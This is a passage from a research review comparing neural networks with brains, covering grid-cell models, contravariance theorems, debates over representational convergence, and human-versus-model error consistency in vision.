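The reply also included code in which bell-shaped place cells did produce lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices were square and depended on heavy *dropout*, which switches off units at random during training. With less dropout or a different learning rate, the lattices vanished, but the network still integrated paths.

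The two sides disagree less on the main point than their titles suggest. Sorscher and colleagues call the surround essential, and one of their three architectures produced hexagons without receiving any velocity input, so path integration cannot have produced those hexagons. The critics rightly object to the claim, made in the summaries of several prominent papers, that grids arise naturally from learning to path integrate. Predicting grid cells from the task alone would have been wrong for more than nine in ten of these networks.

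Dorrell and Whittington are less troubled by the fine-tuning, since a brain could have the right settings. That is a fair answer when explaining how the brain works, because the brain is already known to have grid cells. But it doesn't help someone predict what an unfamiliar AI system will develop if they don't know its settings or which of them matter.

### Which constraints produce grid cells?

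Path integration does contribute, however, by aligning the hexagonal patterns as in a real grid cell module. Networks that only have to encode position can develop these patterns, but in two groups with orientations 30 degrees apart. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells need a combination of path integration, a position code accurate enough to distinguish many places, and biological constraints such as nonnegative, limited firing.

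The second condition has a twist, which concerns how one measures accuracy. A *linear* readout adds up the activities of the cells with fixed weights. It can recover a position from place cells, but it can't detect that two particular cells are active together, so combinations are no use to it. Objectives built on linear measures also tend to reward a network for separating positions that it already separates well. Dorrell and Whittington's alternative charges the network, for each pair of positions that it should tell apart, an amount proportional to

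exp(−*d*²/2σ²),

where *d* is the distance between the two codes and σ sets the scale. Moving two identical codes apart by σ cuts the charge from 1 to 0.61. Moving them from 3σ to 4σ apart saves only about 0.01. The network therefore does best to work on the positions it still confuses, and combinations of cells are a good way to separate them.

Dorrell and Whittington computed the best code under each objective, with and without path integration, when neurons are scarce:

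| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. The explanation of grid cells therefore has to include a limit on the number of neurons as well as the task.

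Some of the critics' own work supports the synthesis. In 2022 Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that grids would emerge from a similar list of requirements, including nonnegative activity, path integration and a very large capacity for distinct positions. Schaeffer and others later trained networks that developed several modules. The only other model Dorrell and Whittington know of that derives several aligned modules as the best solution is their own. Both models use the nonlinear objective above.

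Still, researchers assembled these requirements over more than a decade, already knowing the grid pattern they had to produce. New situations are a harder test, and the results there are mixed. Dorrell and Whittington's theory predicts that successive modules lie at small angles to one another, as they do in rodents. But theories of this kind almost always predict regular lattices in three dimensions too, and animals moving through three-dimensional space have irregularly scattered firing fields.

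Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) avoid the most disputed ingredient, ready-made place cells, in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*. They trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict a simulated animal's next sensations from noisy, partly masked sensations and signals about its turning and speed. Each unit could excite other units or inhibit them, but not both, a restriction on real neurons called Dale's law. The network developed 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. The place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rats. In three dimensions, the grid-like units had locally ordered fields similar to those in flying bats.

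This is the best evidence so far that a network can develop grid cells without targets designed to produce them. It still does not support the simple claim about path integration, because grid-like units also emerged when Wang and colleagues removed the motion signals. They suggest that the network could then infer its movement from changes in its sensory input. The biological restrictions seem to matter more. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and none remained when each unit could learn its own resting level of activity.

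These counts should be treated with some caution. Across ten repetitions with different random seeds, the full model averaged 30 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19, so a count of 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. The threshold for hexagonal symmetry was also low, at 0.3 compared with 0.8 in Schaeffer and colleagues' survey. In a sweep of 1,000 settings with an even lower threshold, place cells emerged in almost every setting, but grid-like patterns still depended on the noise and the masking. This network, too, developed only one module.

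### The same pattern from a different mechanism

When a network does develop grid cells, it is natural to assume it uses them as the brain does. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, the *continuous attractor* model, the grid cells integrate the animal's movements. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) showed that such a circuit can produce regular triangular grids from the animal's speed and heading alone.

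The circuit keeps a bump of activity among the cells of a module and moves it as the animal moves. Each grid cell excites partner cells that have the same lattice, and each partner is most active when the animal travels in a particular direction. Partners that are most active during eastward travel send their output back to grid cells whose lattices lie slightly further east, so they push the bump east when the animal walks east. Neuroscientists have found both the partner cells and signs of the shifted connections, which strongly supports the model.

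Standard trained networks appear to navigate mainly with units other than grid cells. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network of 4,096 units, based on the design of Sorscher and colleagues, to navigate three environments. They then deleted units and measured how much navigation worsened. Deleting the most grid-like units did about as much damage as deleting units at random. Deleting units from another group of 604 did much more, and with 200 of them deleted the network could hardly integrate paths. Most of this group resembled *band cells*, which fire in parallel stripes across the arena. The group shared only 56 units with the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

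Band cells can track position because a position in two dimensions is two numbers. A set of band cells whose stripes repeat along the direction **k** encodes the phase φ = **k**·*x*, which is how far the animal is through the current stripe. After a step Δ*x*, the phase becomes φ + **k**·Δ*x*. Two sets with different directions track both dimensions, and because each phase runs in a circle, the two phases form a torus, or doughnut. The activity of a module of grid cells in the brain has this shape. In Schøyen and colleagues' network, the activity of the band-like cells had it too, but that of the most grid-like units did not.

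*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* gives grid units a larger role. It proposes that velocity signals go first to band cells, that band and grid cells then integrate the path together, and that the position is read out from the grid cells. The paper also models a brain circuit on the same plan and suggests that grid cells may not be the main integrators in animals either. If so, the networks are more like the brain than they seem. But the connections recorded so far fit the attractor model better, and Dorrell and Whittington consider the two mechanisms fundamentally different. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that integrates paths without any grid cells, but it does not conclude that grid cells are useless for path integration in animals.

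A high score for predicting brain activity would not have revealed the difference. Aran Nayebi and colleagues found in 2021 that networks of this type predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the networks with the highest scores also had the most varied activity, measured by how many independent dimensions it spans. More varied activity is easier to fit statistically to brain recordings, whether or not the network computes anything the way a mouse does. Schaeffer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, but two other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

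The difference in mechanism matters for predicting the effects of a change. Mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at path integration. By analogy, removing the trained network's grid units should impair its navigation, but in Schøyen and colleagues' experiment, this impaired it no more than removing the same number of units at random.

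## Do harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions?

A network can integrate paths without relying on grid cells, so path integration in a small simulated arena must allow a range of solutions. A harder task might allow fewer. If so, premise 3 of the argument from shared task constraints, that few solutions exist, would be more plausible for the difficult tasks that brains and advanced AI systems both perform than for toy problems.

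The *contravariance principle* in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and that those solutions are more alike. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Task A then rules out every system that B rules out, and perhaps more. Their example compares telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background, which very many networks could do, with sorting the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 categories, which far fewer could do.

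Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology. By definition, a harder task has fewer solutions, but those solutions need not be more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie along a line at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so that two of them are 4.4 apart on average. If a harder task rules out the middle three, the remaining two are 10 apart. The definition of "harder" also doesn't rank most pairs of tasks by difficulty, since a system that plays chess well may be unable to recognise faces, and vice versa.

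Whether hard tasks have similar solutions is an empirical question, and Cao and Yamins largely treat it as one. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they expect similarity only in the respects that matter for doing the task. Their main evidence is that networks trained to recognise objects predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex much better than untrained networks do. This would be a strange coincidence if the task put no limits on how networks could solve it. But shared images or a shared style of learning could also produce the match, as they seem to for edge filters, and some later vision models are better at the task but less brain-like.

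### From similar layers to matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems. Their networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit's weighted sum of inputs, *z*. A common choice is the *ReLU*, max(*z*, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two layers are *weakly aligned* if an affine map turns the sums of one into the sums of the other for every input:

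*z*ᴮ = *Tz*ᴬ + *a*,

where the matrix *T* loses no information and *a* is a fixed shift. They are *strongly aligned* if the individual units match, apart from rescaling. For example, if network A has two units with sums *z*₁ and *z*₂, and network B has two units with sums *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂, the layers are weakly aligned, because adding and subtracting B's sums recovers A's. But no unit in B matches a unit in A.

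The first theorem implies that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit whose nonlinearity matters to the task has a matching unit in the other network. This is because a ReLU's output bends where its sum crosses zero. In the example, A's next layer bends at inputs where *z*₁ = 0 or *z*₂ = 0, while B's bends where *z*₁ = −*z*₂ or *z*₁ = *z*₂. An affine map can mix, stretch and shift a layer's activity, but it can't move a bend to different inputs. The next layers therefore can't be weakly aligned unless the units before them match.

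Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by a number *m* for each layer. This is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network of the given general design must use in that layer to bring its loss down to a chosen level. If the layer has *d* units, then

fraction of units aligned ≥ *m*/*d*.

If *m* = 80 and *d* = 100, at least 80 per cent of the units match. If *m* = 5 and *d* is still 100, the guaranteed minimum is 5 per cent. The minimum also falls when the network has more units than it needs. With *m* = 80 and *d* = 1,000, it is 8 per cent, although the true figure may be higher.

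Real layers are never perfectly aligned, so a second version of the theorem allows for error:

fraction of units closely aligned ≥ *m*/*d* − *e*²/(κ²*d*).

Here *e* combines the mismatches at the two layers, and κ is a constant that depends on the set of networks and on how close a match has to be. With *m* = 80 and *d* = 100, *e* = 3κ gives 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71. With *e* = 9κ, the result is 0.80 − 0.81 = −0.01, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated κ for real architectures, so the theorem does not yet give a figure for any actual pair of networks.

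### How alignment spreads backward

The first theorem starts from layers that are already similar. Another theorem requires only that two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at the last layer compared. Their units then match one layer earlier, which makes the units match in the layer before that, and so on. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

The argument works because a layer's output is a sum of nonlinear functions, one for each unit in the previous layer. Two networks with different units could produce the same output only if different nonlinear functions added up to the same total. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, for networks without redundant units, this happens only at exceptional weight settings, which have zero probability of being picked at random.

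Small differences at the end can grow on the way back, however. Let *e* now be the mismatch at the last layer, let *L* be the most by which a mismatch can grow in one step back, and let θ, between 0 and 1, be the required closeness of a match. If *L* is the same at each layer, then *n* layers back

fraction of units closely aligned ≥ 1 − *e*²*L*²ⁿ/((1 − θ)²*d*).

With the invented values *e* = 0.1, *L* = 2, θ = 0.5 and *d* = 100, the guarantee five layers back is about 59 per cent. Six layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

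### Do brains and large models meet the assumptions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task. They acknowledge that this depends on assumptions nobody has checked.

Requiring nearly equal outputs is stricter than requiring equal performance. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time may be wrong about different images, in which case their last layers are not aligned. Chowers and Weiss's networks with frozen first layers are therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. However, similar accuracy is not enough to infer that two networks have matching units. It is also unclear what should count as the last layer in a brain, since the visual system supplies information for memory, movement and much else.

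Minimality is doubtful for large models, which often have far more weights than they seem to need. Yamins and Nayebi reply that *m* should be compared with the width of a layer rather than the total number of weights. They add that language models keep improving as developers enlarge them along with their data and computing power, which suggests that the extra units improve performance. This is reasonable, but *m* depends on the chosen level of loss. A very wide model may need nearly all its units to reach its own best performance and far fewer to perform as well as a person. Human performance is the relevant level in a comparison with humans, so the guarantee is weaker. Yamins and Nayebi also speculate that saving energy favours minimality in brains, but spare cells would help a brain keep working when others die.

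The probability-zero result assumes that the weights are spread over the whole space of possible weights, but training chooses them in a way that is far from random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour the exceptional settings, but they leave the question open. Differences in architecture are a smaller problem in their theory, because the theorems extend to networks of different depths and widths if their layers can be paired up. How to pair layers with the areas of a brain is less obvious, because signals in a brain also travel backward from later areas to earlier ones.

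The result differs again for *transformers*, the networks behind most language models. A transformer has attention components, which combine information from different words, and small ordinary layers. Both add their results to a running total called the *residual stream*. Yamins and Nayebi show that units can match inside the small layers and that something similar holds for attention. The residual stream need only be weakly aligned, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. If the whole total were rotated and the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match, the model would compute essentially the same thing. Researchers who compare two transformers coordinate by coordinate in the residual stream may therefore miss matching units elsewhere.

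### Experiments with recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the contravariance principle in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Solution degeneracy* is the variety of internal solutions among systems that do a task equally well. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and path integration. They trained the networks in sets of 50, started each network in a set from different random weights, and stopped training it soon after it reached a fixed level of error.

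They made tasks harder mainly by adding channels. This fits Cao and Yamins's definition well, because a network that can handle three independent channels can also handle two. As the tasks got harder, the networks became more alike in their dynamics (how their activity changes over time) and in their performance on trials longer than those in training. Longer delays and an additional objective had the same effects in the pulse-comparison task.

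The networks' weights, however, became more different. Yamins and Nayebi regard this as compatible with their theory, since networks can implement the same computation with their units reordered or rescaled, or with redundant units added. Reordering and rescaling don't explain the difference here, because Huang and colleagues' measure already ignores the order of the units, and their networks used a nonlinear function (tanh) whose units cannot in general be rescaled without changing the computation. Redundant units could still explain it, but the theorem about backward alignment assumes that there are none. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that in harder tasks, the weight settings that work well lie further apart.

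Huang and colleagues compared static representations using a measure based on correlations between linear combinations of units, and found that the representations did not follow the same pattern as dynamics. The experiments therefore support contravariance for how a computation unfolds over time, but they do not clearly support it for the kind of similarity that the theorems describe.

The effect of network size is also hard for the theory to explain. In a later article with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) report that wider networks were more alike in weights, dynamics and behaviour when the experiments held constant how strongly training reshapes a network's initial features. The bound *m*/*d* gets weaker as layers get wider, and Cao and Yamins recommend networks just large enough for the task. Huang and Rajan had expected wide networks to agree more because extra capacity helps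 gradient descent find good solutions. If that is why they agree, the cause is how the networks learn rather than a shortage of solutions to the task.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* that such agreement can be misleading. In one of their tasks, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to add up the signal that the cue selects. They trained 40 networks in the standard way, using ten random seeds for each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 found the same solution, which stores the running total as a steady pattern of activity. Someone who looked only at these networks might wrongly conclude that the task had a single solution.

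Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks on the same task, with an added penalty for activity that could predict a standard network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but they kept the total in oscillating activity with no steady pattern. The alternative solutions to the study's tasks did better than the standard ones in some difficult conditions outside the training range. Brain recordings also show memories held in changing patterns, so the solution that gradient descent usually finds may not be the one the brain uses.

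A defender of contravariance can answer that these tasks are easy, and that the principle predicts many solutions for easy tasks. But the 40 networks agreed even though other solutions existed, and networks could do the same on a hard task. In other experiments, ordinary training has produced different solutions to the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a rich set of solutions for each task it examines, with differences that appear when the networks have to extrapolate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, and warns against drawing conclusions from a single training run.

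### How researchers measure alignment

To measure *representational alignment*, researchers present the same inputs to two systems and compare the resulting activity. The methods differ in what has to agree:

| Method | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | How well weighted sums of one system's activity predict the other's |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Whether the pairs of inputs that are more alike in one system are also more alike in the other |
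| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The same kind of pairwise similarities, including their relative sizes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each input |

For CKA, one makes a table *K* for each system containing the similarity between every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activity. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*ᴬ, *K*ᴮ⟩ / (‖*K*ᴬ‖ ‖*K*ᴮ‖),

where the numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the overall size of each table. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional.

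The neighbour score is simpler. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the two systems, the score for *n* inputs is

(1/*nk*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)|.

With *k* = 10, two systems that share three neighbours for each input score 0.3, however far away those neighbours are.

These choices affect the result. If one network contains ten copies of a unit and another contains one, linear regression can ignore the copies, while RSA and CKA count them. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many models in which scores from regression, RSA and CKA correlated with one another at only 0.64 to 0.73. They still expect the choice of method to matter little for hard tasks, after correcting for such irrelevant differences. A dispute about large models gives reason to doubt this.

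### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if their architectures, objectives and kinds of data differ. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and treated images and text as two partial views of one underlying world. One of their arguments resembles contravariance. As López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, each added task rules out representations that don't work for it, so fewer representations work for a system with many tasks. Unlike contravariance, which is about systems that solve the same task, the Platonic hypothesis covers systems that solve different tasks in the same world.

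Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. But Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the trend is very weak when similarity is measured with CKA. The result is also not clear evidence of independent convergence, because the language models learned from human text.

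Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that bigger models get higher scores partly by chance. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and it increases with their effective number of dimensions. If two layers have 100 and 400 effective dimensions, pairing 1,024 pictures and captions at random gives an average CKA of about √(100 × 400)/1,023, or 0.20. The chance level for ten nearest neighbours is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

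To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They took a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − τ)/(1 − τ),

with negative values set to zero. Suppose that a small model scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2, and a large one scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and about 0.17, so the apparent advantage of the large model is reversed.

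Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other global measures also lost most of their trend, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

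Bangachev and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because every model represents an object by a few of its attributes, but different models weight those attributes differently. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in every model, while the exact distances would vary. The researchers also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones, as one would expect if scarce data makes representations noisy.

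In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues compared measures that differ in two ways at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore used a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that pairs of models shared. This overlap also increased with capability after calibration, whereas agreement on exact distances was much weaker, both locally and globally.

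In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues replied to both studies. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result.

In their reply to Gröger and colleagues, Shi and colleagues focus on calibration itself. The threshold depends mainly on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If the highest chance score grows faster than the real score as models get bigger, calibration can remove or reverse a trend, as in the example above. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. For the Pythia models, where the real score grew faster, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89.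 When they compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they examined. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their evidence supports no more than that. The LLaMA-1 comparison covered only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would not. The neighbour result is also less secure than either side's main argument suggests. In the BLOOMZ language models, normalising the activity differently changed the trend at middle layers from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

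Agreement between models can also rise while remaining low. Shi and colleagues measured what percentage of the ten nearest neighbours vision and language models share, using sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The median fell from 9.1 per cent in the smallest set to 0.85 per cent in the largest. Both figures are above the roughly 3.9 and 0.06 per cent expected by chance, but most neighbours were different. The fall is partly because nearest neighbours are closer in a larger set, which makes the comparison finer. Models may therefore agree that dogs are more like wolves than like lorries, but disagree about which two photographs of dogs are most alike.

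The evidence on brains is mixed as well. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found several in which larger language models predicted brain activity better. But in one study that controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage shrank or reversed. If more tasks leave fewer possible representations, training on many kinds of instructions should also improve prediction. It did so by 6 per cent on average in one study, but made no significant difference in another that controlled for model size.

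### What would a hard task be for a motive?

Contravariance applies to systems that have to meet the same performance target. In object recognition, the target is clear because a photograph of a dog has a correct label. The target a motive has to meet is much less clear. Players with many different motives can make good chess moves, and a stronger opponent rules out a motive only if nobody with that motive could learn to play well enough.

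Survival and reproduction are difficult tasks that could shape the motives of all living things, but bacteria, oaks and humans manage them in very different ways. Cao and Yamins accept that evolutionary goals may sometimes constrain organisms only weakly, and that each species has its own niche. A more specific task, such as raising helpless children in a group of rivals and allies, may be compatible with far fewer motives, but AI systems don't have to do it.

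Yamins and Nayebi's theorems don't avoid the problem, because they assume nearly equal outputs. If the outputs include what a system would choose in every possible situation, assuming a human's and an AI system's outputs match comes close to assuming they have the same motives. If the outputs cover only situations that arise in training, the two could match in those situations and still pursue different things in others. Huang and Rajan's networks show a similar mismatch in a much simpler setting. When training reshaped the networks' features more strongly, their dynamics became more alike, but their performance on unfamiliar trials varied more.

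Developers could make training a hard test of a system's motives by rewarding particular choices across a very wide range of situations, including ones where a selfish or careless system might choose differently. Perhaps only a few motives would produce the rewarded choices in all of them. But whether those motives were humanlike would depend on which choices the developers rewarded, and they could reward choices that few humans would make without making the test any easier.

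## Can humans and networks perform equally well by different means?

People and networks often get about the same number of answers right, but the theorems about convergence require more than similar accuracy. A network can match a person's score on a set of photographs but fail on different ones, or succeed for different reasons, and you can't tell this from the score alone.

### Which images do they get wrong?

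*Error consistency* is the extent to which two observers fail on the same images. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it, because two accurate observers will agree most of the time however they work. As Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) explain in *Beyond accuracy*, people and networks are often nearly always right, so their few errors are the most informative trials. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

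κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *o* is the proportion of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the proportion expected if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose a person and a network each get eight out of ten pictures right. Then *e* = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends only on how many misses they share. If they miss the same two pictures, κ is 1. If they share one miss, they agree on eight pictures and κ = (0.8 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.38. If they share none, they agree on six and κ is −0.25.

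Kappa (κ) has two limitations. It ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so a network that calls a bear a truck counts as agreeing with a person who calls it a dog. It also depends partly on accuracy. If a person gets eight of ten pictures right and a network gets all ten right, they agree on eight, exactly as many as chance predicts, so κ is 0. A network far more accurate than people therefore can't have a high κ.

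*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model errors on images grouped by how hard people found them. Models trained on both images and text had the most consistently humanlike errors, but no model came close to the error consistency between two people. On moderately hard images, several models did come close to the level of agreement between people in which wrong answers they chose. Convolutional networks were more humanlike at some levels of difficulty, and vision transformers at others.

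### Shape and texture

Another test makes shape and texture conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) put the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the result as an Indian elephant with 63.9 per cent confidence, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. People nearly always classify such pictures by shape.

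When Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to rely on shape instead. A network can therefore label photographs well in at least two ways, and the training images determine which one it learns.

Researchers measure *shape bias* by discarding the answers that match neither the shape nor the texture in a picture and calculating what proportion of the rest match the shape. If a network names the shape in 600 pictures, the texture in 400 and something else in 200, its shape bias is 0.6. But a network that names the shape in only 30 pictures, and neither the shape nor the texture in the rest, has the maximum shape bias of 1.

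Newer models vary widely in shape bias. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.96 for people, 0.99 for the image generator Imagen, and 0.60 for a large OpenCLIP model, which learned to match images with captions. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen more humanlike. Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes the fine texture.

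They tested this by blurring the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose, and its error consistency with people went from 0.28 to 0.37, which is higher than Imagen's 0.31 and closes about half the remaining gap to human level. The best blur also roughly matched the filtering in human vision when people see a picture for only a fifth of a second, as they did in these experiments. So people and networks differed partly because they received different amounts of detail. This violates premise 2 of the argument from shared task constraints, that the AI system faces the same problem under the same constraints, but it is easy to correct.

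### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Two different inputs are *metamers* for a network if they produce the same activity at some stage of it. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels gives 8 for both (3, 5) and (7, 1), so no later unit that depends only on this sum can respond differently to the two pairs. Any system that recognises objects has to ignore some differences, such as changes in lighting, and its metamers show which differences it ignores.

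In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They then used gradient descent to change the pixels of random noise, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the noise produced almost the same activity. Later stages depend only on earlier ones, so they also responded in the same way, and the network gave both images the same label.

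If people ignored the same differences, they would recognise the new image as well. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort such images into 16 categories. People did worse on metamers from later stages, and scored almost at chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Five networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels and networks that recognise speech. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on graphs also ignore too many differences.

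Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. This is consistent with the argument, because neither brains nor networks ever had to recognise this kind of noise, so neither evolution nor training favoured a particular response to it. The experiment shows that systems that share a task can still respond very differently outside the situations in which they learned it. It is weaker evidence that people and networks process ordinary photographs differently.

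Making a metamer requires access to a network's internal activity, so outsiders can't run this test on closed commercial models.

### Do better networks become more like brains?

If the task pushed networks towards the human solution, more accurate networks should be more humanlike. For several years they were. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks had become worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex as their ImageNet accuracy increased.

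*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports this reversal, or at least a plateau, on three benchmarks. On the first, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting the responses of monkey neurons, up to about 70 per cent accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half the variance. Above that level, predictions got worse. The second benchmark used separate recordings of how neurons respond to different parts of the same image. Of the several hundred networks tested on it, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

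For the third benchmark, people marked the parts of each image that helped them recognise the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the parts that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to withstand small, misleading changes to its input matched people best. More accurate networks matched people less well, because they relied more on cues such as background texture.

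But accuracy doesn't seem to require this divergence. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, the networks made more humanlike decisions and predicted neurons' responses better. The 2023 paper reports that such networks avoid the trade-off between accuracy and brain prediction. Training can therefore reach a solution closer to the human one, but ordinary training on internet images doesn't favour it.

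Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size, architecture and data. They fitted these curves to the alignment scores, with *C* as the amount of computation used in training:

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

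The first curve approaches a perfect score, whereas the second never exceeds 0.48. But the first rises so slowly that halving the remaining distance to a perfect score takes about 100,000 times as much computation (2^(1/0.06)). The prediction of perfect alignment therefore goes far beyond the data.

Both trends can hold because the two scores measure different things. The behavioural score measures how closely a network's confusions between objects match a primate's. A network can do well on it just by learning which objects look alike. The neural score measures how well the network's activity predicts the responses at many individual recording sites, and those responses also reflect things that don't affect the label. As networks improve, their answers can therefore become more like ours without their internal activity doing so.

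The same distinction explains why Linsley and colleagues' third benchmark declined while behavioural alignment rose. Two systems can both mistake wolves for dogs even if one looks at the muzzle and the other at the snow. Gokce and Schrimpf may have found a plateau in neural alignment, and Linsley and colleagues a decline, because they studied different networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained standard designs on labelled photographs, while Linsley and colleagues included later models trained on much larger collections from the internet.

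### More accurate than people, and sometimes as consistent

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models tasks based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes. One task was to name the object in a filled silhouette, choosing from 16 options. Ten people who had already done this task averaged 72 per cent accuracy, and the average error consistency between pairs of them was 0.489.

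Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the error consistency between people. These four appear below with two models that did not match it:

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
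| SigLIP-B/16 | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |

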